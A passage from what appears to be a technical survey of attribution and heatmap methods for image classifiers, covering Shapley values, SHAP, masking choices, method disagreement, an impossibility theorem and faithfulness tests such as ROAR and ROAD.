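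In the main tests, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent of pixels from each method's map, filled in the rest by interpolation, and measured the class probability. On a standard vision transformer, SEAMS scored 74.2 per cent, against 56.4 for DAVE, 51.0 for integrated gradients and 23.7 for extremal perturbations. SEAMS optimises for almost exactly this test, so it was likely to lead. But its masks did not work only because of quirks in one network, since those made for a small vision transformer scored 53.6 per cent on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, compared with 58.8 on the original network.

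The ranking changed when the researchers removed the most important pixels first. SEAMS lowered the average class probability to 39.7 per cent, but three other methods lowered it further, the best two to 23.2 per cent. This fits the difference between evidence that is sufficient for a classification and evidence that is necessary. For a basket of strawberries, SEAMS marks only one berry or a few, so removing them leaves plenty of evidence behind, while DAVE marks all the berries.

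The masks also depended on the network. Repeated runs on one network gave similar masks, with a correlation of about 0.84. Masks for the vision transformer and ConvNeXt-Tiny correlated at only 0.27, so two networks can reach the same label from largely different pixels.

In these tests, SEAMS took about 49 seconds and 6,000 forward and backward passes per image, while DAVE took about one second. Cutting the optimisation to a tenth of its length reduced the time to 5 seconds. On the first 100 images, it also raised the probability from 73.1 to 79.6 per cent, because longer optimisation makes the masks smaller than the 10 per cent that the test keeps.

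### Searching gigapixel images

A scan of a tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, and a tumour may cover a tiny part of it. Small squares would take too many runs. Covering an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels one 8-pixel square at a time takes more than a million runs. Larger squares need fewer runs but can miss small evidence.

Danese and colleagues therefore search from coarse to fine. Their method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), works like this on images larger than the network's normal input:

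1. Divide the image into 16 large squares. Replace the detail in one square at a time with coarse block averages, and record the change in the class score.
2. Split a square into quarters if its effect is more than a quarter of the largest effect at that level, and test each quarter.
3. Continue until the squares reach a minimum size, which is 8 pixels for ordinary images and one 224-pixel patch for slides.
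4. Cover random combinations of regions in 127 more runs, and fit an additive model to rank the areas that the search didn't split.

If the method splits at most k squares at each of ℓ levels, the search takes at most 17 + 4kℓ runs. An 8,192-pixel-wide image has 8 levels, so with one split per level it needs 49 runs, or 176 including the random masks. In artificial scenes with a single target, the method took 188 to 222 runs, and doubling the image's width added only 4.7 runs on average. Evidence spread over the whole image would take many more runs, because many squares would need splitting.

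Danese and colleagues tested WaFR on a classifier for lymph-node slides of 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels. It needed a median of 176 classifier runs, and the classifier could reuse earlier results for unchanged parts of the slide. WaFR scored 0.949 for ranking tumour patches above nearby patches, compared with 0.625 for occlusion and 0.922 for h-Shap, another coarse-to-fine method. The difference between WaFR and h-Shap was not statistically significant. On one timed slide, WaFR took 6.3 seconds and h-Shap took 255.

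WaFR's main advantage over h-Shap is therefore speed. Grad-CAM located tumours better than WaFR on these slides, and removing the patches it ranked highest also lowered the tumour probability more. Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, but someone who has that access may have little reason to use a search method.

The search can also miss redundant evidence. If a slide has two tumours and either is enough for the classifier, altering one hardly changes the score, so the method may not search inside it. The random masks sometimes cover both, but only at a coarse resolution. On crops of real tissue, WaFR's highest point fell inside the marked lesion in 52 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on image size, compared with at least 99.5 per cent in the artificial scenes. Some of the misses on real tissue may not be errors, because the classifier can use tissue outside the lesion.

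### What to put in place of missing pixels

Covert and colleagues describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which output it examines, and how it summarises the effects. For images, how to remove features is the hardest choice, because a network expects a value for every pixel.

Grey and black covers take little computation, but photographs with large blank squares are rare in training data, so it is unclear how a network should respond to them. The score may fall because evidence was removed or because the cover looks unfamiliar. The cover can even create evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background "balloon". A black cover also leaves black objects unchanged, as a black baseline does.

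Blurring avoids sharp edges but often removes too little information. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring small regions hardly affects a good classifier, which can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and the remaining colours. They therefore use a plain colour when they delete pixels to test a heatmap, and a blurred image when they add pixels back.

Trędowicz and colleagues measured how much the filling matters by using the same SEAMS masks with two backgrounds. These are the class probabilities when only the masked region stays visible:

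| Image | Blurred background | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Coucal (a bird) | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Spaniel | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Carousel | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average of ten images | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The mask for the coucal seems to contain all the evidence the network needs when the background is blurred, but very little when it is grey. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the difference to the rough context that survives in the blur. The grey may also have disrupted the network, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

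Interpolating from nearby pixels also leaks information. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept a random 10 per cent of pixels and interpolated the rest, a vision transformer gave the correct class a probability of 51.6 per cent. Keeping a solid central box of the same area gave 13.5 per cent, and keeping the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest gave 28.3 per cent. The random pixels were no more important than the others, but they were evenly spread, so the interpolation could rebuild most of the picture.

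Covert and colleagues argue for a different solution, which is to average the network's output over everything that could plausibly fill the gap, given the visible pixels:

$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here S is the set of visible pixels. They show that this is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the rules of probability. Prediction difference analysis approximates it for small patches. For larger gaps, researchers use generative models, which fill in a plausible continuation of the scene. FIDO-CA, from 2018, does this while searching for a sufficient region. Agarwal and Nguyen later built such a model into LIME and two other methods, and reported that the heatmaps became less sensitive to the methods' settings.

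However, realistic filling can hide a feature that the network relies on. If a method covers one of the fingers by which a BagNet recognises a tench, and the generative model paints a new one, the score stays the same and the finger gets no attribution. This correctly measures what the finger adds to the information in the other pixels, since the rest of the hand already implied a finger. But someone checking whether a network relies on irrelevant features wants to know which pixels it uses. This is the earlier difference between ignoring a feature and changing it. The generative model also makes mistakes, so a strange heatmap may reflect those and not the classifier's.

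Some networks, such as vision transformers, don't need a filling for the covered parts. A vision transformer processes a list of patches, each of which carries its position, so software can leave patches off the list. In 2022, Jain and colleagues compared this with blacking out patches. Black patches pushed a ResNet towards unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle", while a transformer's prediction was much more likely to stay the same when patches were missing.

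The slide classifier in Danese and colleagues' tests discards areas without tissue before classification, so a fully covered patch normally drops out. Switching from block averages to plain grey left its heatmaps unchanged. The network for photographs of industrial products can't drop any areas, and the same switch lowered the share of attribution in the box around the defect by 9 percentage points.

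Dropping patches works only for networks that process images as patches, and it can remove only whole patches. The training data may also have included few incomplete images. The positions of the remaining patches still reveal the outline of the gap, so a dog-shaped gap could itself be evidence for a dog.

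## Shapley values and what the methods have in common

LIME hides many regions of an image at once, but its attributions depend on how it weights the samples. The Shapley value considers every combination of features, and its weights follow from a few axioms. Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way for the players of a game to divide what they earn together.

### The Shapley value

For a classifier, the features are the players. The value function v(S) is the class score (or probability) when only the features in the set S are present. Suppose the features enter one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the score when it enters. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

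In the example used for LIME, the probability of "dog" is 0.9 with the head and body visible, 0.6 with only the head, 0.2 with only the body and 0.1 with neither. The head adds 0.5 if it enters first and 0.7 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The body adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1.

With n features there are n! orders, and many of them put the same set S before feature i. Grouping these orders gives the usual formula, in which N is the set of all features:

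$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With three features, for instance, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains just one of the other two features, and 1/3 when S contains both.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies these four axioms:

- Efficiency is another name for completeness. The values add up to v(N) − v(∅).
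- Symmetry requires equal values for two features that add the same amount to every set of the others.
- Dummy requires a value of 0 for a feature that never changes v.
- Additivity requires that when two value functions are added, each feature's values are added too.

No other division satisfies the axioms, because the value function is a sum of interactions and the axioms determine how each one is divided. The interaction of a set of features is the value they add jointly, beyond what the set's smaller subsets add. In the dog example, the head adds 0.5, the body adds 0.1, and the pair adds another 0.2. For each interaction, features outside the set get nothing by the dummy axiom, and those inside share it equally by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, each feature's total is the sum of its shares over all the interactions. The head gets 0.5 + 0.2/2 = 0.6, as before.

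### Evidence held twice

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions because existing general methods removed one feature at a time and so missed duplicated evidence. Their example is the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either 1 is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so neither seems to contribute.

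Their value function is the average prediction over all possible values of the unknown features, with every value equally likely. With both values unknown, three of the four combinations give 1, so the average is 3/4. Knowing either value raises the average to 1. Whichever value enters first adds 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/8 when averaged over the two orders.

Checking every set of features takes a lot of computation, as it did for INSITE. In a 2009 version of the method, Štrumbelj and Kononenko also had to retrain the classifier for every set. The 2010 version keeps the original classifier and estimates the average from a random sample.

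### SHAP

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended this method to connect it with other explanation methods. The best-known version of the idea is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. They noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three earlier uses of Shapley values all produce an explanation of the form

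$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. The explanation is itself an additive model, built for a single prediction.

Lundberg and Lee require three properties:

- Local accuracy means that with all the input's features present, g equals the score of the original model.
- Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets an attribution of 0.
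- Consistency compares two models. If a feature adds at least as much in the second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not be lower in the second.

They then prove that only Shapley values have all three.

Consistency rules out integrated gradients, for example. With inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0, the models min(x₁, x₂) and x₁x₂/3 both score 1 when both inputs are present and 0 when either is missing. Each input adds the same amount in both models, so consistency requires it to get the same attribution in both. Shapley values give 1/2 to each input in both models. Integrated gradients give 1 and 0 in the first model but 1/2 and 1/2 in the second, because the slopes along the path differ. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the half-bright images along the path should count. Shapley values use only inputs in which each feature is either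 fully present or missing.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee also found the sample weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. If k of M regions are visible, the weight of the sample is

$$\pi = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

With four regions, a sample with one or three visible regions has a weight of 1/4, and a sample with two has a weight of 1/8. The formula gives infinite weight to the fully visible and fully covered images, which forces the fitted model to match the classifier's output exactly on both. LIME instead gives a sample less weight the more it differs from the original image.

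LIME does not have this requirement. In the dog example with equal weights, its fitted model has a constant of 0.05 and predicts 0.05 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.85 for the whole photograph instead of 0.9. The coefficients happen to equal the Shapley values, but the explanation lacks local accuracy.

The regression method, KernelSHAP, estimates all the attributions from the same samples. Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer runs than estimating each feature's Shapley value separately. For deep networks, they also proposed Deep SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them using DeepLIFT's multipliers. This is faster but only approximate.

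### Trees of regions

Calculating Shapley values exactly for 20 superpixels takes about a million runs of the network, one for each combination. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so even a large random sample covers almost none of the combinations. Software therefore calculates Shapley values for regions. Superpixels are one option, but the method can't correct misplaced edges.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that divides the image step by step. The SHAP software's version cuts rectangles in half and calculates an approximation called the Owen value. Suppose the left half of an image contains regions A and B, and the right half contains C and D. A's attribution is its average effect over four situations, with B visible or hidden and the right half entirely visible or entirely hidden. The ordinary Shapley value would also include situations in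 which only one of C and D is visible.

This shortcut can change the result. If a score is 1 when regions A, B and C are all visible and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value of each is 1/3. The Owen value gives 1/4 to A, 1/4 to B and 1/2 to C, because C is the only region in its half that matters. Both sets add up to 1, but the Owen values depend on where the software cut the image.

A tree with d levels of splits has 2ᵈ regions, and each needs 2ᵈ situations, so the total number of situations is 4ᵈ, or about a million at ten levels. In practice, the software is limited to a fixed number of runs, which Rashid and colleagues set at 100 to 1,000 in their tests. At each step, it splits the region with the largest total attribution.

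Their own method, ShapBPT, builds the tree from the image. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the neighbouring regions that together have the smallest combination of colour range, area and perimeter. Splits then tend to follow the edges of objects, so isolating an object takes fewer splits.

Rashid and colleagues report that ShapBPT's maps matched the shapes in images better than existing methods' maps did, and that participants in a 20-person study preferred them. But the sharp outlines come partly from the photograph, as they do with gradient times input. The method assumes that pixels of similar colour have similar attributions, and when it stops splitting a region, it divides the region's attribution equally among its pixels.

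### Different value functions give different Shapley values

The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has defined the score for when features are missing. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common value functions. The single-reference version replaces missing features with fixed values, the marginal version draws values from other examples regardless of the visible features, and the conditional version draws values that fit the visible features.

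Suppose a score equals x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley values are:

| Value function | Nothing known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

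In the last row, x₂ gets half of the credit although the model never uses it, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, which applies to the value function, not the model. The conditional version would therefore mislead someone checking whether a classifier uses a watermark. The marginal version avoids this mistake, but it requires running the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

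The marginal and conditional versions give the same Shapley values if the features are independent, but neighbouring pixels are not independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but used the marginal one in their experiments because it was easier to compute. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes that most software also uses the marginal version. Two heatmaps labelled "SHAP" can therefore show different quantities, depending on which version was used.

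### A score on which most methods agree

For a linear score, the choice of method matters much less. Take

$$S = 0.5 + 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$$

at the input (1, 3, 2), with a baseline of 0 for every feature. The score is 0.5 + 2 − 3 + 1 = 0.5, the same as the baseline's score, so complete attributions must add up to 0.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the slopes | (2, −1, 0.5) |
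| ExplainD's bars | the terms of the score | (2, −3, 1) |
| Gradient times input | 2 × 1, −1 × 3, 0.5 × 2 | (2, −3, 1) |
| Occlusion | 0.5 − (−1.5), 0.5 − 3.5, 0.5 − (−0.5) | (2, −3, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | constant slope × distance from the baseline | (2, −3, 1) |
| Shapley values | each input adds the same amount in every order | (2, −3, 1) |

Only the plain gradient differs, because it measures sensitivity. ExplainD would display two bars of length 3, one for the class and one against it.

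Gradient times input no longer agrees with the others if a term is curved. If the term 2x₁ becomes 2x₁², its value at x₁ = 1 is still 2, so ExplainD, occlusion and Shapley values still give 2. The slope there is now 4, so gradient times input gives 4. Integrated gradients average slopes that rise steadily from 0 to 4, which also gives 2. For any additive model, the four methods other than gradient times input give each feature the difference between its term at the input and its term at the baseline.

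### Scores on which the methods disagree

They can disagree when features interact. The score min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) is like the expression "1 OR 1", since either input is enough to bring it to 1. With a baseline of 0, the methods give these results:

- The gradient is (0, 0), because the sum of the inputs is 2 and the score stopped rising at 1.
- Occlusion also gives (0, 0), because the score remains 1 when either input is set to 0.
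- Integrated gradients follow the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each input gets 1/2.
- DeepLIFT's Rescale rule compares the sum, which rises from 0 to 2, with the score, which rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 1/2, so each input gets 1/2.
- Shapley values give the input that enters first 1 and the other 0. The average is 1/2 each.
- RISE, with all four masks equally likely, averages the score over the two masks that leave an input visible. The score is 1 under both, so each input gets 1.

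The score max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is the opposite case, because at (1, 1) it needs both inputs. The same calculations give:

| Method | Either input is enough | Both inputs are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
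| RISE | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The three complete methods divide the score sensibly, but their attributions are the same in both cases. Occlusion's attributions differ, although they add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other. Occlusion is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to know whether the decision would stay the same if one region were removed, even though it satisfies fewer axioms.

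### Three frameworks

Ancona and colleagues brought several backward methods into one formula, which multiplies an input's difference from the baseline by a modified gradient. The methods differ in what they use in place of the slope of each activation function h, where z is a unit's sum on the image and z′ is its sum on the baseline:

| Method | Replacement for the slope |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | h′(z), the true slope |
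| Basic LRP rule | h(z)/z |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (h(z) − h(z′))/(z − z′) |

Integrated gradients use the true slopes and average them along the path.

The formula also shows why LRP can depend on how a network is built. If a single unit computes min(1, x₁ + x₂), then at the input (1, 1) z is 2 and LRP's factor is 1/2, so each input gets 1/2. Another network can compute the same function in the form 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) its ReLU is off, so LRP gives both inputs 0 and assigns the whole score to the constant. DeepLIFT gives each input 1/2 in both networks, although it can depend on the construction in other cases.

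Covert and colleagues' three choices (removal, output and summary) help explain why methods that remove features disagree. In the example where either input is enough, occlusion, RISE and Shapley values all work from the same four scores, 0 with no inputs and 1 for every other combination. Their answers differ only because they summarize those scores differently. With real images, they usually also differ in how they fill in the removed pixels.

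Sarpong and Commey cover both kinds of method with five choices:

| Choice | Question | Example of a method it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What is the score without a feature? | SHAP |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | DeepLIFT |
| Path | Which inputs lie between the reference and the image? | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME |
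| Conservation rule | What does each layer pass back? | LRP |

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which one is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This is true when the question is how to divide credit between two inputs that work together. But some more specific questions, such as whether the class would change without a certain region, have a correct answer that can be found by running the network.

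### How much the methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most counted it as a disagreement if the most important features, their order or their signs differed, but didn't expect the numbers themselves to match.

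The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients. On seven-feature data about criminal defendants, gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This fits the fact that gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient times input and integrated gradients measure attribution.

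For images, they explained ResNet-18's predictions on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad produced almost unrelated pixel rankings, with a correlation of 0.001. Other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

These figures don't show that LIME and KernelSHAP are more reliable. Both fit an additive model to masked images, and both used regions taken from hand-drawn object outlines. A photograph usually has only a few such regions, while the gradient methods ranked tens of thousands of pixels. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad disagree partly because, again, the first measures attribution and the second measures sensitivity.

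Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition, neither of which is evidence about what the model computed.

Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven followed a personal rule such as using a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's statement that 86 per cent relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do therefore refers to 12 people.

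*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This could make explanations less confusing for users. But it changes the model being explained, and two methods that agree can both be wrong.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether someone who sees only the attributions can tell how the score would respond to a small change in one feature. For example, a user might want to know whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

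Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, or the average score of the baselines if there are several. A method is linear if, in an additive model, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own term. The marginal version of SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients where the slopes it needs exist.

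Suppose a score depends on only one pixel, which has the value 2 in the image and 0 in the baseline. All three of these models have a score of 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image:

| Score as the pixel goes from 0 to 1.5 | Score as the pixel goes from 1.5 to 2.5 | Slope at 2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises from 0 to 0.5 | rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 | 0 | 1 |
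| rises from 0 to 1.5 | falls from 1.5 to 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Every complete and linear method gives the pixel an attribution of 1 in all three models. A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that brightening the pixel would raise the score. The gradient does distinguish the three models.

The theorem generalises this example. For any two ways the score could behave while a feature moves within a certain interval around its current value, the proof constructs two models, one with each behaviour, that receive the same attribution. It changes each model outside the interval until the difference between the image's score and the average baseline score has the desired value.

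This requires two assumptions. Some baseline values must lie outside the interval, and the possible models must include those that follow the chosen behaviour inside the interval and straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption if the chosen behaviour is also made of straight pieces.

Now consider any test that uses the attributions to decide between the two behaviours. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that it correctly chooses the first. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the second behaviour, that it correctly chooses the second. The theorem states that

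$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1, so no such test can guarantee better results than random guessing.

The result concerns the worst case over all possible models. It doesn't prove that attributions are uninformative for a typical trained network, or that they fail to divide the score correctly. It also doesn't prove that a set of reasonable axioms is contradictory, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it that way. The proof doesn't cover the conditional version of SHAP.

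The problem comes from the difference between attribution and sensitivity, which the theorem makes precise. Interactions aren't the cause, because the models in the proof are additive. The theorem doesn't show that the gradient is a good general explanation, since the gradient is only certain to give the right answer for sufficiently small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, including convolutional networks for handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. They changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range and checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the effect or identify the pixels with the largest effects. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, as were gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. On data with named features, the last three sometimes did much better.

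The image results show that even sensitivity methods can fail at changes of this size. But the experiment tested individual pixels, so it provides little evidence about whether a heatmap can identify an important region.

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the features and running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. The calculation assumes a known limit on how quickly the score can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

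## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

Running the network shows how a score changes when one pixel changes. A whole heatmap is a broader claim about the model, and for an ordinary network nobody has the correct heatmap to compare it with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what was important to a model, we would not need to estimate it.

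An outline of the object can't serve as the correct answer for a heatmap. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3. A map that highlights the whole digit looks right, but it doesn't explain why the network chose 3 over 8. The empty space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke, is strong evidence for a 3.

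Researchers therefore test for faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model computes, in indirect ways:

- Removal tests destroy the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the network's output falls.
- Randomization tests replace the learned weights with random ones and check that the heatmap changes.
- Planted-evidence tests use images or models in which the researchers decided where the evidence is.
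- Manipulation tests look for changes that alter the heatmap but not the prediction.

### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

Samek and colleagues proposed a removal test with four steps:

1. Rank small regions of the image by their attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked region with random values, run the network and record the class score.
3. Do the same with the next region, without restoring the earlier ones.
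4. Average the fall in the score over all the steps, and then over many images.

For one image, the result is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big[ S(x^{(0)}) - S(x^{(k)}) \big],$$

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". If a score of 0.9 falls to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the AOPC is (0 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4 = 0.475. If it falls to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the AOPC is only 0.3, because the heatmap found the important regions later.

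Samek and colleagues tested heatmaps on 5,040 images, using regions of 9 by 9 pixels. LRP did better than the sensitivity map and the deconvnet. However, the researchers had helped to develop LRP, and a sensitivity map was not meant to show which pixels account for the score.

In 2018 Petsiuk and colleagues split the test into two scores. The deletion score is the area under the class-probability curve as pixels are removed from the image, starting with the highest-ranked, so lower is better. The insertion score is the same area as pixels are restored to a blurred image in the same order, so higher is better.

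Both tests run the network on damaged images, which may cause errors regardless of the heatmap. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a new ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

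This makes a random ranking hard to beat. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested heatmaps for a classifier of plant diseases. The two attribution methods had deletion scores of 0.356 and 0.340, while random removal scored 0.225 (lower is better). The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame, so that removing a compact region leaves plenty of evidence. Another likely reason is that random removal speckles the whole leaf, which disrupts the network more than a single hole does. On the insertion test, both methods beat the random ranking.

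Danese and colleagues found a similar failure with LIME on photographs of industrial products. In their version of the deletion test, LIME's maps scored 1.130 and random maps 0.927.

Another common test multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how far the class probability drops. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes how Poppi and colleagues showed the weakness of such tests with Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that is 1 at every pixel except one in the corner. Fake-CAM outperformed the best real methods because multiplying by it leaves the image almost unchanged, so the probability hardly drops.

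### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own test, ROAR (remove and retrain), gives the network a chance to get used to the damage:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
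4. Repeat the training five times, because accuracy varies from run to run.

A better heatmap should make the accuracy fall further. In 2018 Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods this way on three collections of photographs. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than the individual maps it averages, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

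The first of ROAR's three weaknesses is that it tests a new network, not the one that produced the heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration shows why this matters. They made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the class, and ranked the other 12 as most important. Accuracy fell quickly as these 12 were removed without retraining, but with retraining it stayed the same until the four informative features began to go. They conclude that retraining correctly exposes the bad ranking.

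However, all 16 features also contained the same strong noise, so the original model could use the 12 to subtract the noise from the other four. If it did, removing the 12 was bound to hurt it, and the test without retraining was right about that model. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It carries no information about the class by itself, but the model uses it. ROAR measures how much information about the class was in the removed pixels and can't be recovered from the remaining ones.

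The second weakness is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Suppose a heatmap marks exactly the white strokes of a handwritten digit on black. Replacing those pixels with grey leaves a grey digit, which a retrained network can still recognize easily. An ideal heatmap would then get the worst possible result.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) addresses this with ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed area harder to see. It also skips the retraining, which saves nearly all the computation. With this filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of the eight methods tested. The rank correlation between the results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94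 when the least important were removed first.

The third weakness is a bias toward blurry heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished heatmaps without using the model or the data. Such processing can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR result. Across three image collections, blurrier maps tended to score better, and ROAD showed the same pattern. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that its own method came slightly behind Grad-CAM until the researchers smoothed its maps, after which the two performed similarly.

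The likely cause is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A speckled map selects scattered pixels for removal, so a retrained network can get the same information from the pixels beside them, and ROAD's filling can rebuild them. A blurred map selects whole patches, which are harder to replace. Speckle may therefore partly explain the poor results for gradients and integrated gradients in 2018.

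### Randomizing the weights

If a heatmap stays the same when a network loses everything it has learned, it can't explain what the network learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back toward the input, and compares each new heatmap with the original. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, then compares the heatmaps of the two networks.

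According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, many methods were insensitive to both changes. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, and Sixt and colleagues' result on rules that keep only positive contributions.

Yona and Greenfeld objected that the outcome may depend on the images as much as on the method. If a white digit lies on a black background, for example, only the strokes differ from a black baseline. Any complete attribution must then assign the whole difference in score to the strokes, whether the weights are trained or random. Similar maps would be correct in that case, so their similarity doesn't count against the method.

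Binder and colleagues raised two further objections in 2023 and concluded that the test can't rank methods. First, a method can pass by being noisy, since two maps of unrelated noise look different whatever the network does. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. Feature maps with strong responses are still likely to have a large influence on the output, so a faithful heatmap should keep some of its original pattern.

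These objections limit what we can conclude when a method passes the test, but the test is still useful for rejecting methods whose maps hardly change on photographs even when every layer is random. It gives little reason to prefer a gradient to Grad-CAM, or either of them to LRP.

### Planting the evidence

If researchers build the image themselves, they know where some of the evidence must be. In the grid test, they join four photographs of different classes into one large image and compute the heatmap for one class. The attribution should fall in the quarter showing that class, and a uniform map would put 25 per cent there. Danese and colleagues used 500 such grids, each 448 pixels wide, for each network.

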